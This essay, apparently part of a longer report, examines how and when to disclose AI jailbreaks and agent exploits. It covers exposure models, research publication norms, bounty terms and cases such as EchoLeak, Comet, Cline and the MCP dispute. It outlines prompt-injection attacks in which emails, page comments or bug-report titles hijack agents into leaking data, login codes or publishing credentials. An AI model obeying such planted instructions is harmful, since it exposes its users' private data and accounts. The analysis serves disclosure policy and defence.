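Exact prompts may also stop working quickly. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the widely shared versions. The underlying mechanism often still worked in a new form. Publishing a prompt may therefore help unskilled attackers briefly, while publishing the method helps skilled ones for much longer.

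There is some evidence that dangerous people want to use jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to plan attacks and design explosive devices, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports make it hard to dismiss misuse as hypothetical. However, they do not establish whether the attackers learned from research papers, online forums or their own experiments, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how much harm one more paper would do.

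Attackers can usually move faster than companies, as the third premise requires. Someone can paste a published prompt within minutes, while Anthropic needed 19 days to restore Fable 5 with a new classifier. Replacing cryptography takes even longer. OpenAI and Anthropic are hurrying to do so in their own systems but don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027.

If a complete fix will never exist, however, the third premise would justify permanent secrecy, which would leave the people at risk unable to protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. There was no simple remedy short of replacing the whole system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. But a landlord who read the research could at least decide whether the convenience of a master key was worth the risk.

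The fourth premise depends on who is reporting and to whom. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a British government tester describes finding and reporting attacks and helping OpenAI and Anthropic to fix them. Barton-Cooper, reporting as an individual, emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply, although he had included redacted evidence that the model had given clear steps for building a chemical weapon.

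Private disclosure can also fail to reach some defenders. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to governments, safety institutes, developers of leading models and established security researchers. A small firm that runs a customer-service chatbot on one of the vulnerable models would not obviously qualify, even though its customers may be exposed.

### The case for publishing

Publishing an attack puts pressure on companies, helps other defenders, lets outsiders check safety claims and makes research reproducible. These benefits require different levels of detail.

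Of the reasons to publish, pressure on vendors has the best evidence, at least in software. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If AI companies responded the same way, a fix that would take a month on average without disclosure would take about 12 days with it.

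Publishing an attack technique evidently does not make every company defend against it. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which other companies already had defences. Researchers had published the attacks, and some of the defences were public too, but two large companies' models were still vulnerable.

Naming the vulnerable companies might work better. FAR.AI ranks models without publishing the successful prompts, and customers can still use the ranking to choose between models. So a finder can put some pressure on a company by revealing only that the flaw exists and which systems it affects.

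This is harder when the company denies the flaw, as software vendors often did until they saw a working demonstration. A finder could show the demonstration to a trusted third party instead of publishing it, though the public would then have to rely on that party's judgement.

A published prompt can also pressure a company into making the wrong fix. Blocking the exact text in the news is the quickest way to end the embarrassment, but close variants may still work. Publishing the class of technique, with success rates on variants the company has not seen, would make a narrow fix less attractive.

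Other defenders usually need more than the name of the affected product. Many-shot jailbreaking worked on several companies' models, and Anthropic hoped that telling more researchers about it would speed up work on a mitigation. AISI's publication also gives advice that anyone who runs a classifier can use without the withheld code. Its attack needs hundreds of thousands of queries, many of which the classifier blocks, so AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. AISI's testers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and the companies would probably have banned ordinary accounts quickly.

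Checking a claim can require the most detail. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A claim to have made an attack on AES somewhat faster is much harder to check, even with a formal proof, because experts must confirm that the proof is about the right statement. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme from the US standards process. The withdrawal would have been much harder to justify if nobody could have examined the attack.

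Secrecy about the December findings did visible harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Neither the companies nor the government has said whether the flaws break any standard completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

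The companies still had a good reason to say so little. Defenders can replace the old cryptography without knowing what is wrong with it, so publishing the method would have helped attackers more than defenders. Whether the companies should have named the affected algorithms is harder to judge, because the names would have helped organisations decide which systems to replace first but would also have shown attackers where to look.

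The same approach would work badly for most jailbreaks. Developers have no equivalent of the post-quantum standards that they could adopt without knowing about the attack. A developer usually needs at least one working example to train a classifier, but the public does not need to see it.

Banning this kind of research would be a mistake. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. The two companies also cite her for the point that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same flaws. But a researcher can accept both points and still withhold a particular attack until people have replaced the systems it breaks.

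### Whether software's norms carry over

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the largest versions at first because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the delay also used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed access to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and published it to show that delay was futile.

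The arguments borrowed from software security make sense for software because of how its flaws get fixed. Vendors can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Other people are also fairly likely to find the same flaw. When all of this is true, publishing after a short delay does little harm and helps a lot.

Misuse of AI often exploits something that nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people trust familiar voices, and a warning cannot easily change that habit without making them distrust genuine calls too. Defenders also cannot count on detecting AI-generated material, because an attacker can use a public detector to train a system that evades it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication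 makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They weigh only the effects on security, not the general benefits of open science.

Their paper predates ChatGPT and concerns AI research in general, so applying it to jailbreaks takes some care. Hosted models are as easy to update as other online software, but an update usually only mitigates the problem, and a later attack may use a variation of the published method.

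How much of an attack to publish depends on the harm it could cause as well as on the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies most strongly to biological jailbreaks, since there may be no treatment or vaccine for a new pathogen. It applies less to prompt injections, because users who are told about them can protect themselves.

### A simple model of exposure

One way to compare private reporting with immediate publication is to count the days on which an attacker knows a technique that still works. Suppose that an attacker has a fixed chance *q* of finding the technique on any given day, and that the company fixes it after *T* days. The chance that an attacker knows it by day *k* is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. Adding this up over all *T* days gives:

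Expected exposure = *T* − (1 − *q*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*) / *q*

Suppose a private report would lead to a fix on day 30, while publishing the technique would lead to one on day 10 but let attackers use it from the start.

| Daily chance of rediscovery | Private report, fix on day 30 | Publication, fix on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (about 20% a year) | 0.3 days | 10 days |
| 1% | 4 days | 10 days |
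| 2.8% | 10 days | 10 days |
| 10% | 21 days | 10 days |

Publication and the private route are equally good if the chance that an attacker finds the technique is about 2.8% a day, or 57% within the month. Publication is better only if rediscovery is more likely than that. The private route is much better at the rates researchers have estimated for software, but it could be worse for a jailbreak that anyone could assemble from forum posts.

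The result also depends on how quickly the company acts. If the chance of rediscovery is 1% a day, reporting privately leads to less exposure than publishing as long as the fix arrives within about 47 days. If the fix took 90 days, private reporting would mean about 31 days of exposure.

Publishing at once can be better than reporting privately if companies ignore reports. Suppose a company does nothing, the finder publishes after 90 days, and publication prompts a fix 10 days later. Expected exposure is then about 41 days. If companies ignored one report in six, always reporting privately would do about as badly as always publishing at once. Publishing after 30 days of silence would cut the 41 days to about 14, so a private report is much safer when the finder does not wait indefinitely.

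The model treats all days of exposure as equally harmful, which favours publication. A day when one attacker knows a technique is probably much less dangerous than a day when everyone does. Even at a 10% daily chance of rediscovery, the private route would be better if a day of public knowledge did more than about twice as much harm as a day when only one attacker knew. But a criminal who finds a technique alone may use it for months before anybody notices, while publication also alerts defenders.

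It also assumes that the fix ends the exposure. If the company can only block the published version of the attack, attackers can keep adapting the method, and publication continues to cause harm after day 10. Other companies may need longer to respond, and nobody can withdraw copies of an open-weight model. These omitted factors mostly strengthen the case for withholding the method, but they are not reasons against announcing that the flaw exists.

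A limited announcement may be better than either extreme. Suppose a finder reports the details privately but tells the public that a named product has a serious flaw. The publicity might bring the fix forward from day 30 to day 15, while the hint doubles the daily chance of rediscovery from 1% to 2%. Expected exposure would fall to about 2 days. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a finder should consider each level of detail separately. Enough detail to put pressure on a company may help attackers only a little.

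### What a research paper should include

Academic researchers also have jobs and recognition to gain from publishing. In an essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected to a machine-learning conference, Rando argues that the field no longer learns much from most new jailbreak papers. He compares them to entries in ImageNet, a long-running contest in which teams competed to label pictures slightly more accurately. A typical paper changes a known technique and reports that it works 5% more often on models already known to be vulnerable.

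Rando would ask whether a paper reveals a new kind of weakness or only exploits an old one better. Breaking a defence that its makers call robust would count as new, and so would studying a new kind of product, but another fictional scenario or another way of encoding a request would not. He notes that researchers still test defences with the original 2023 suffix attack rather than its slightly improved successors, which suggests that the improvements did not matter much.

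Rando also reports the reply that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers have to help. He accepts this, but still thinks authors should ask themselves the question first. Others say that even incremental papers train new researchers and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, though he would like newcomers to work on more promising problems where possible. A third reply is that models are getting safer in practice. He credits most of that progress to complicated closed systems that outsiders struggle to evaluate.

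Combining old techniques may not be interesting science, but in FAR.AI's tests it revealed that two widely used models lacked defences their competitors already had. Customers and governments can use that result even if researchers learn nothing from it about why models fail. However, the combinations themselves do not necessarily belong in a paper, because a small improvement to a known attack has little scientific value to weigh against the risk of releasing a working tool.

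Researchers who want others to reproduce their work have traditionally released everything. JailbreakBench, a widely used set of tests, requires people who submit attacks to make them public. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard AI tests, and found that known jailbreaks raised the overall share of unsafe answers from 11% to 19%.

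They published each model's overall grade, the scoring rules and the evaluator's measured error rates. They also published results for each type of harm and each category of attack, averaged across all the models. They withheld the prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks. Withholding these protects the test as well as the public, because a developer that had the prompts could train its model to refuse them and get a better score without making the model safer. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions.

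A published result can't be taken back, so Maple and colleagues judged each release by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They decided not to publish how each model did on each type of harm. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average across models, since an attacker could use a ranking to choose which model to try.

The team plans to publish individual models' results on child sexual abuse material once it can give reliable margins of error. This is more surprising, because such material has no lawful purpose, which seems a good reason for secrecy. But child-safety experts told the team that organisations fighting abuse could use the results. Waiting for reliable margins is sensible, since a mistaken result could point offenders to a model or wrongly reassure the people trying to stop them.

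Controlled access weakens scientific scrutiny because the organisation that ran the test also helps decide who may check it. Critics without the right affiliation could struggle to get access. For dangerous attacks, controlled access is probably still better than public release if some of the reviewers are independent of both the testers and the companies they tested.

### Whether AI can rebuild an attack from a summary

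Withholding the details of an attack works only if attackers cannot easily work them out from the published summary. A professional who had help took several weeks to reproduce AISI's attack, which suggests that missing details can be hard to recover. But Timm and colleagues built many of their working techniques from ideas they found in papers and online discussions, so a general description is sometimes enough for a skilled person.

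AI systems could give the same ability to people with less skill. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) found that models were good at carrying out attack strategies supplied by experienced human testers. Models have improved a lot since then. According to Birch, Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in HAWK after working largely by itself for about 60 hours. People had studied the scheme for two years without finding it. A model that can discover an attack without a hint could presumably rebuild many attacks from a good summary.

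An attacker who understands an attack still has to carry it out, however. A model can study a published signature scheme on a private computer, but an attack like AISI's requires sending hundreds of thousands of queries to the target company, which may notice them. The attacker also needs a model that will help. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, though an attacker could use a weaker open-weight model.

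Before a mitigation exists, publishing only a summary of an attack can be riskier than publishing everything. Suppose, in the exposure model, that a summary appears while the company is working on a fix planned for day 30, and that AI help raises the daily chance of rediscovery from 1% to 5%. Expected exposure then rises from about 4 days to 15, compared with 10 days if everything is published and the company fixes the problem quickly.

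Before releasing a summary, a finder can test whether it gives away the attack. In a controlled setting, a colleague who has not seen the attack could give the draft to a capable model and ask it to reconstruct the technique. If the model succeeds within a few hours, the summary reveals nearly as much as the full method, and the finder should cut it down or hold it back until the company has a mitigation. The finder would have to repeat the test for later papers, because next year's models may be able to reconstruct an attack from a summary that is too vague for current ones.

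## Disclosing exploits of AI agents

The disclosure rules of ordinary software suit agent exploits much better than they suit jailbreaks, because an agent exploit has a clear victim and violates clear permissions. The agent's developer can also assign the flaw a CVE identifier and a CVSS score, and can update the software around the model, such as the filter that checks outgoing links. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but accepts reports of attacks that reliably hijack someone else's agent.

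The fit is much worse when the developer tries to fix the cause. A better filter blocks one way for data to get out, but the model still cannot reliably distinguish material it should read from instructions it should obey. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss of the security company Aim Security compares an agent to "a person that does everything he reads". A developer can therefore truthfully announce that it has fixed a reported attack while the underlying weakness remains.

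### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw, which it called EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal this data by sending an employee one email. The email contained instructions that seemed meant for its human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into a web address, which the employee's software then contacted without the employee clicking anything.

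Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past a classifier for prompt injections, a filter for outside links and a restriction on which sites Copilot's interface could contact. Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April, but found further problems in May. It deployed a full fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft took five months, which he called "on the (very) high side". He said this was partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

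Aim waited for the full fix and published on 11 June, the same day as Microsoft's advisory. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In both assessments, an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. An agent exploit can get a standard score, but assessors may disagree about how severe it is.

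Aim published almost all the details of its attack on Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the exact form of the links and explains how to make Copilot more likely to retrieve the hostile email. The attack no longer worked against Copilot, but Aim believed that other companies' agents had similar weaknesses and hoped that publication would make those companies "wake up". Those companies' customers had no fix yet. Other developers needed to know which defences had failed, but they probably didn't need the advice on getting the email retrieved. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it also had a commercial reason to attract attention.

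Reddy and Gujral credit coordinated disclosure with preventing harm. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, which is reassuring, but a victim would have had little to notice or report because the attack email told Copilot not to mention it as a source.

### Brave's report on Comet

Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an assistant that can act on sites where the user is already logged in. Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar agent, tested Comet in July 2025. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes hiding instructions in a comment on a public web page. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant followed the instructions, fetched a one-time login code from the user's email and posted it where the attacker could see it. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

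Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July, and Perplexity made a first fix on 27 July. Brave retested the next day, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August it gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication, and on 13 August its tests suggested that the flaw was gone. Brave published an account of the attack, with a demonstration, on 20 August. After further testing, it found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, so it reported the problem again.

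Brave followed most of the norm. It reported the attack privately, retested the fix and published when it thought the fix worked, but the product was still partly vulnerable. A longer embargo might not have helped, because Brave knew of no remaining problem to wait for. It might have helped to include variants of the attack that Perplexity had not seen in the final test.

Chaikin and Sahib give no CVE identifier or severity score for the flaw. Companies that rely on vulnerability databases could easily have missed it.

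### Cline and the stolen publishing token

The best-documented case of 2026 involves Cline, an AI coding tool whose makers had announced five million installations. On 21 December 2025 they added an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub, which hosts their code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Khan (2026) showed in *Clinejection* that an attacker could hijack the agent through a report's title, then steal the credentials Cline uses to publish its software. With those credentials, the attacker could have sent malware to Cline's users as an update.

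Khan, an independent security researcher, reported this privately on 1 January 2026. Khan emailed a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. The only response was a ticket number. Khan published the attack on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched public archives and found that someone else had already used the attack in a hostile bug report on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post. The attacker had apparently copied the technique from Khan, who had tested it on a public copy of Cline's code. Khan waited 39 days to publish, but for most of that time anyone who found the test copy could read the attack.

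Bargury's account is partly inference, because nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Other people were testing similar weaknesses elsewhere at the time, so the attacker might have found this one without Khan's tests.

Cline tried to replace its credentials on 9 February but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which users install its command-line version. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they held working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and harmless program. Cline took about eight hours to correct this. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the company had checked an npm management page, which showed no active tokens even though one still worked.

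The public notice rates the incident's severity as low. Bargury objects that it is "as high as it gets". The low rating is reasonable for what happened to users, who got an unwanted but harmless program. But the same token could have delivered malware, so Bargury's rating is closer to right for the underlying flaw.

The hostile report arrived 27 days after Khan's first report. If Khan had published after two weeks of silence and Cline had reacted as fast as it later did, it would have removed the agent before the attack. A 30-day deadline would have ended three days after the hostile report. One case isn't enough to set a general deadline, but a company that doesn't answer gives the finder a good reason to publish sooner.

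### Closing one path or changing the design

Willison (2025) points out that EchoLeak was a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. An agent is vulnerable to this kind of data theft if it can access private data, reads material an attacker can influence, and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The combination helps to distinguish two kinds of fix. A path fix blocks one route, such as a type of link or a particular tool call, but leaves the agent with all three abilities. A design change removes one of them, or restricts it so much that an attacker can't easily use it.

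Microsoft apparently made both kinds of change after EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral, it now strips certain links and images from outside content, which is a path fix. It also reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. This design change would block many differently worded attack emails too, but it would also prevent Copilot from using a supplier's email to answer a question about a delivery.

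A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack, called SearchLeak, needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Even a complete fix for EchoLeak's path could have left Microsoft open to it. Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Varonis published the full attack days after the patch. McCann (2026), in *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, notes that the broader weakness remained unresolved.

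Chaikin and Sahib propose four design changes for browsers:

- The browser separates the user's instructions from the page's contents before it sends them to the model.
- The browser checks each action the model proposes against what the user asked for.
- The user confirms sensitive actions, such as sending an email.
- The browser keeps its agent mode apart from ordinary browsing and gives the agent as few permissions as possible.

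Separating instructions from content isn't enough on its own, and Chaikin and Sahib say the browser must still treat the model's output as potentially unsafe. Confirmation works only if users read what they approve, and someone who has to confirm twenty actions a day will probably stop reading. Isolation is the most dependable of the four because it works even if the model and the user both make mistakes. If an agent that summarises web pages can't open the user's email, a comment hidden in a page can't make it leak a login code from the inbox.

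Reporters who propose design changes can also help companies other than the one that got the report. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser. An outsider usually can't repair a model, but Brave's proposals concern the software around it, which outsiders are better placed to judge. It is therefore more reasonable to ask reporters for a fix for an agent exploit than for a jailbreak.

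After its agent was hijacked, Cline removed it and says that any future automation will only read and won't be able to run commands. It also stopped the machines that publish its software from using stored files that an attacker could tamper with, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular version of the code. A filter for suspicious titles would have been quicker to build than these design changes, but an attacker could have tried new wordings until one worked.

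Companies often have good reason to start with a path fix, because it can stop a known attack while they work on the design. But they should call it a mitigation, so that finders and customers know similar attacks may still work.

### When the company calls the behaviour intended

Sometimes a company doesn't fix a reported problem because it denies that there is a flaw. In April 2026, the security company OX Security published a dispute with Anthropic over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools. To use a tool on the same machine, an application gives Anthropic's official MCP software a command that starts the tool. The software runs whatever command it gets, even if no tool starts. If an application lets a stranger fill in the command, the stranger can take over the machine.

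OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to affected projects. They also asked Anthropic to change the official software, which would have protected many of those projects at once.

Anthropic declined, saying in a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with this kind of connection. The Model Context Protocol project accepts reports of injection bugs in the official software, but its security policy also lists intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities. Attacks between an application and a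 local tool it starts are among the most common of these.

Anthropic has a reasonable case, since the software is meant to run commands, and programmers normally blame the application that passes untrusted text to it. The CVE identifiers that OX obtained also support this case, because they are for individual products. But Anthropic's point about approval applies only to tools that ask the user first. OX attacked several web applications without logging in, and it hijacked the coding tool Windsurf without any action by the user.

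OX answers that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger. That is a good argument for a safer default, but OX overstates what the default would achieve. It suggests that the official software should run only commands on an approved list, and says this would instantly protect every product built on that software. But OX got around such a list in one of the products it tested. An approved list would probably prevent many careless mistakes without stopping every attack.

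Anthropic's rules for Claude Code raise a similar question, because they hold users responsible for the mode that edits files without asking. Someone who turns the mode on to avoid repeated questions has agreed to the agent's edits, but may not realise that hidden text in a downloaded file could control those edits. A clearer warning about this gives the company a better case for blaming the user.

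As a compromise, the same rules let Anthropic pay a small reward of $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. A report can be useful in this way even if the company refuses to change the product.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, has tested this boundary on many products. In August 2025 he published 29 posts about weaknesses in AI agents, mostly coding tools. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and GitHub, among others. It also lists Cline, whose publishing token was stolen several months later. Willison (2025) wrote in *The Summer of Johann* that all the products he had seen by the middle of the month were vulnerable to well-known kinds of prompt injection.

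Rehberger had reported the flaws to the companies before the series began. According to Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), many companies fixed them quickly, some within days. Others ignored the reports for months, a few stopped replying, and some flaws were still unfixed when the series started. Rehberger's paper on the series, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), describes data thefts that needed no click and attacks that persisted in an agent's long-term memory. In the abstract, Rehberger argues that the industry is normalising insecure designs while shifting responsibility to users.

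Rehberger's findings partly support that complaint. Every coding agent in the review had vulnerabilities, which suggests that the cause is a common way of building agents rather than a few careless companies. But some of these companies fixed the vulnerabilities reported to them, so the series also shows that private reports often work.

### What an embargo is for when no fix is coming

An embargo normally protects users while a company prepares a fix. If the company has decided not to fix the flaw, waiting for a fix only keeps users from learning about the risk. A short delay may still be useful, because it gives the company time to write a warning and the makers of affected products time to add their own defences.

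OX's results show the possible extent of such a delay. Of the ten affected products it listed when it published, three had patches, one had a warning, and OX marked the other six only as reported. Naming those six showed attackers where to look, but OX also told the people running them to keep them off the public internet, run them in a sandbox (an isolated environment with few permissions) and block outsiders from changing the configuration. Naming the products was probably right, because the people at risk could act on this advice, and they did not need working attack code to do so.

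A company that considers a behaviour safe has little reason to object when someone describes it. OX says that Anthropic did not object to OX's publication. The rules for Claude Code are less clear, because researchers are asked not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until they get written confirmation. If Anthropic closes a report about the permission prompt as a duplicate of its planned broad fix, the researcher could be left waiting for that fix, which has no stated completion date.

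It would be fairer to require the company either to accept the report and give a target date for a mitigation, or to reject it and let the finder publish after a short period for warnings. If the company doesn't reply, the finder could first announce which feature is unsafe and how to turn it off. Cline's users could have acted on such a warning in January without seeing the exploit method.

Rehberger went further and published details of the attacks, partly to teach developers and testers what to look for. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) adds a second aim of exposing unresponsive companies to encourage them to act. The company's name and the dates of the reports may be enough for that aim.

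### What users and administrators need from a notice

A notice about an agent exploit should help people to find out whether they were exposed, protect themselves and look for damage. The necessary details depend on who runs the software:

| | Installed software | Agent hosted by its developer |
|---|---|---|
| What was exposed | Affected and fixed versions | The product, the plan and the dates of exposure |
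| What to do | Update, or go back to a safe version | Change a setting or disconnect a tool |
| Signs of compromise | Unexpected files, programs or changes | Log entries to search for, or an answer from the company |

Cline's notice is a good example of disclosure for installed software. GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) names the one affected version and the first fixed one, gives the hours when the bad version was available, and lists the Cline products that were unaffected. It also explains how to check the installed version and remove the unwanted program, which users can do without knowing how an attacker hijacked the agent.

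The public record for EchoLeak was much less helpful. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish security institute's copy of the record, has a severity score and a one-sentence description, but no range of versions. Microsoft updates Copilot itself, so administrators needed dates rather than version numbers. Ravia says that no setting could have prevented the attack and that most organisations using Copilot were very likely at risk until the fix. To find out whether anyone had stolen their data, administrators had to rely on Microsoft's statement that no customers were affected.

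Such assurances are only as reliable as the checks behind them, so a company should say how it checked. Khan had advised users to avoid updates until Cline could confirm that they were safe. Six days before the bad release, Cline told Khan that it had revoked every credential and that users did not need to do anything. Anyone who resumed updating because of this answer could have installed the bad release, version 2.3.0. After the incident, Cline began testing that revoked credentials no longer work.

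It can be hard to tell customers how to spot a compromised hosted agent. In 2026 Varonis found that someone with basic permissions in Google's Dialogflow CX, a service for building chatbots, could take over all the agents in a project. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports that Google patched this between April and June, and that the researchers advised customers to review their audit logs and inspect their agents' code by hand. Inspecting the code matters more, because the attack was nearly undetectable in Google's ordinary logs.

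Customers may have no useful logs of an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which a hostile email made ChatGPT's research agent leak data from a connected mailbox. The data went out from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have no record of it. In such cases, the developer has to search its own records and tell affected customers what it finds.

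## Waiting periods, confidentiality agreements and payment

A finder who reports a flaw privately gives up the freedom to talk about it, at least for a while. Under an embargo, the finder can talk about it after a set date or event, such as the release of a patch. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that can last as long as the parties choose. Anthropic and OpenAI both use NDAs with no stated end in their biology bounties, so a participant may never be free to describe a jailbreak, even years after the company has blocked it.

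An end date also gives the finder some leverage, because the company knows that publication is coming even if it ignores the report. Under an open-ended NDA, the company can ignore the report and the finder still can't publish.

### What finders agree to

Anthropic's biology bounty pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers, the names of other participants or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

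OpenAI used to run its biology campaigns for limited periods. In July 2026, it replaced them with a permanent private programme, the Bio Bounty, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The programme started with GPT-5.6 and is meant to move on to later models. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) if OpenAI accepts them. In the previous round, the NDA covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

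Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the US government had forced the model offline. The programme pays nothing but is much more permissive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies.

0DIN is an intermediary that buys reports about many companies' models. Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* traces this kind of business to iDefense, which started buying software flaws in 2002. A finder can first send 0DIN a short abstract. Within three working days, 0DIN tells the finder whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much it would pay. The finder then submits the details and keeps them confidential for two weeks while 0DIN checks them. If the two sides agree on a contract, the details stay confidential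 until 0DIN publishes.

| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI Bio Bounty | Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Anyone | Most adults with no business ties to Mozilla or the vendor |
| What the finder may publish | That they take part | Nothing about the findings | The jailbreak | 0DIN publishes it and offers credit |
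| When | Only with consent, even after a fix | No end date | After agreeing the timing | For jailbreaks, when 0DIN decides they no longer matter |
| May the finder tell other companies? | Only with consent | Unclear | Yes | Not while the report is confidential |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | None | $15,000, but $500 to $1,000 for most jailbreaks |

None of the four gives the finder of a jailbreak a fixed publication date. For flaws in applications, 0DIN gives the vendor up to 120 days, but publishes within 30 days if three attempts to reach the vendor over two weeks fail. For flaws in the models themselves, 0DIN waits until it judges "in our sole discretion" that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models, so a jailbreak that nobody manages to block could stay confidential indefinitely.

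Another drawback is that 0DIN contacts the vendor only after it has a contract with the finder, so the vendor may not hear about the problem or start on a mitigation for the first two weeks or more.

### How the companies report other people's flaws

OpenAI and Anthropic also find flaws in software that other people maintain, and decide when to publish them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 90 days for flaws Anthropic reports before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that date, the deadline is 30 days if they are high-severity or critical and 45 days otherwise. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. A maintainer who is making progress can usually get another 14 days, or seven for a flaw under attack.

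Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 4 January 2027. If the maintainer has not replied by 19 January, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes on 3 February. If the maintainer releases a patch on 20 January, Anthropic can announce the flaw that day, but it would generally withhold the full technical details until 19 February so users have time to install the patch.

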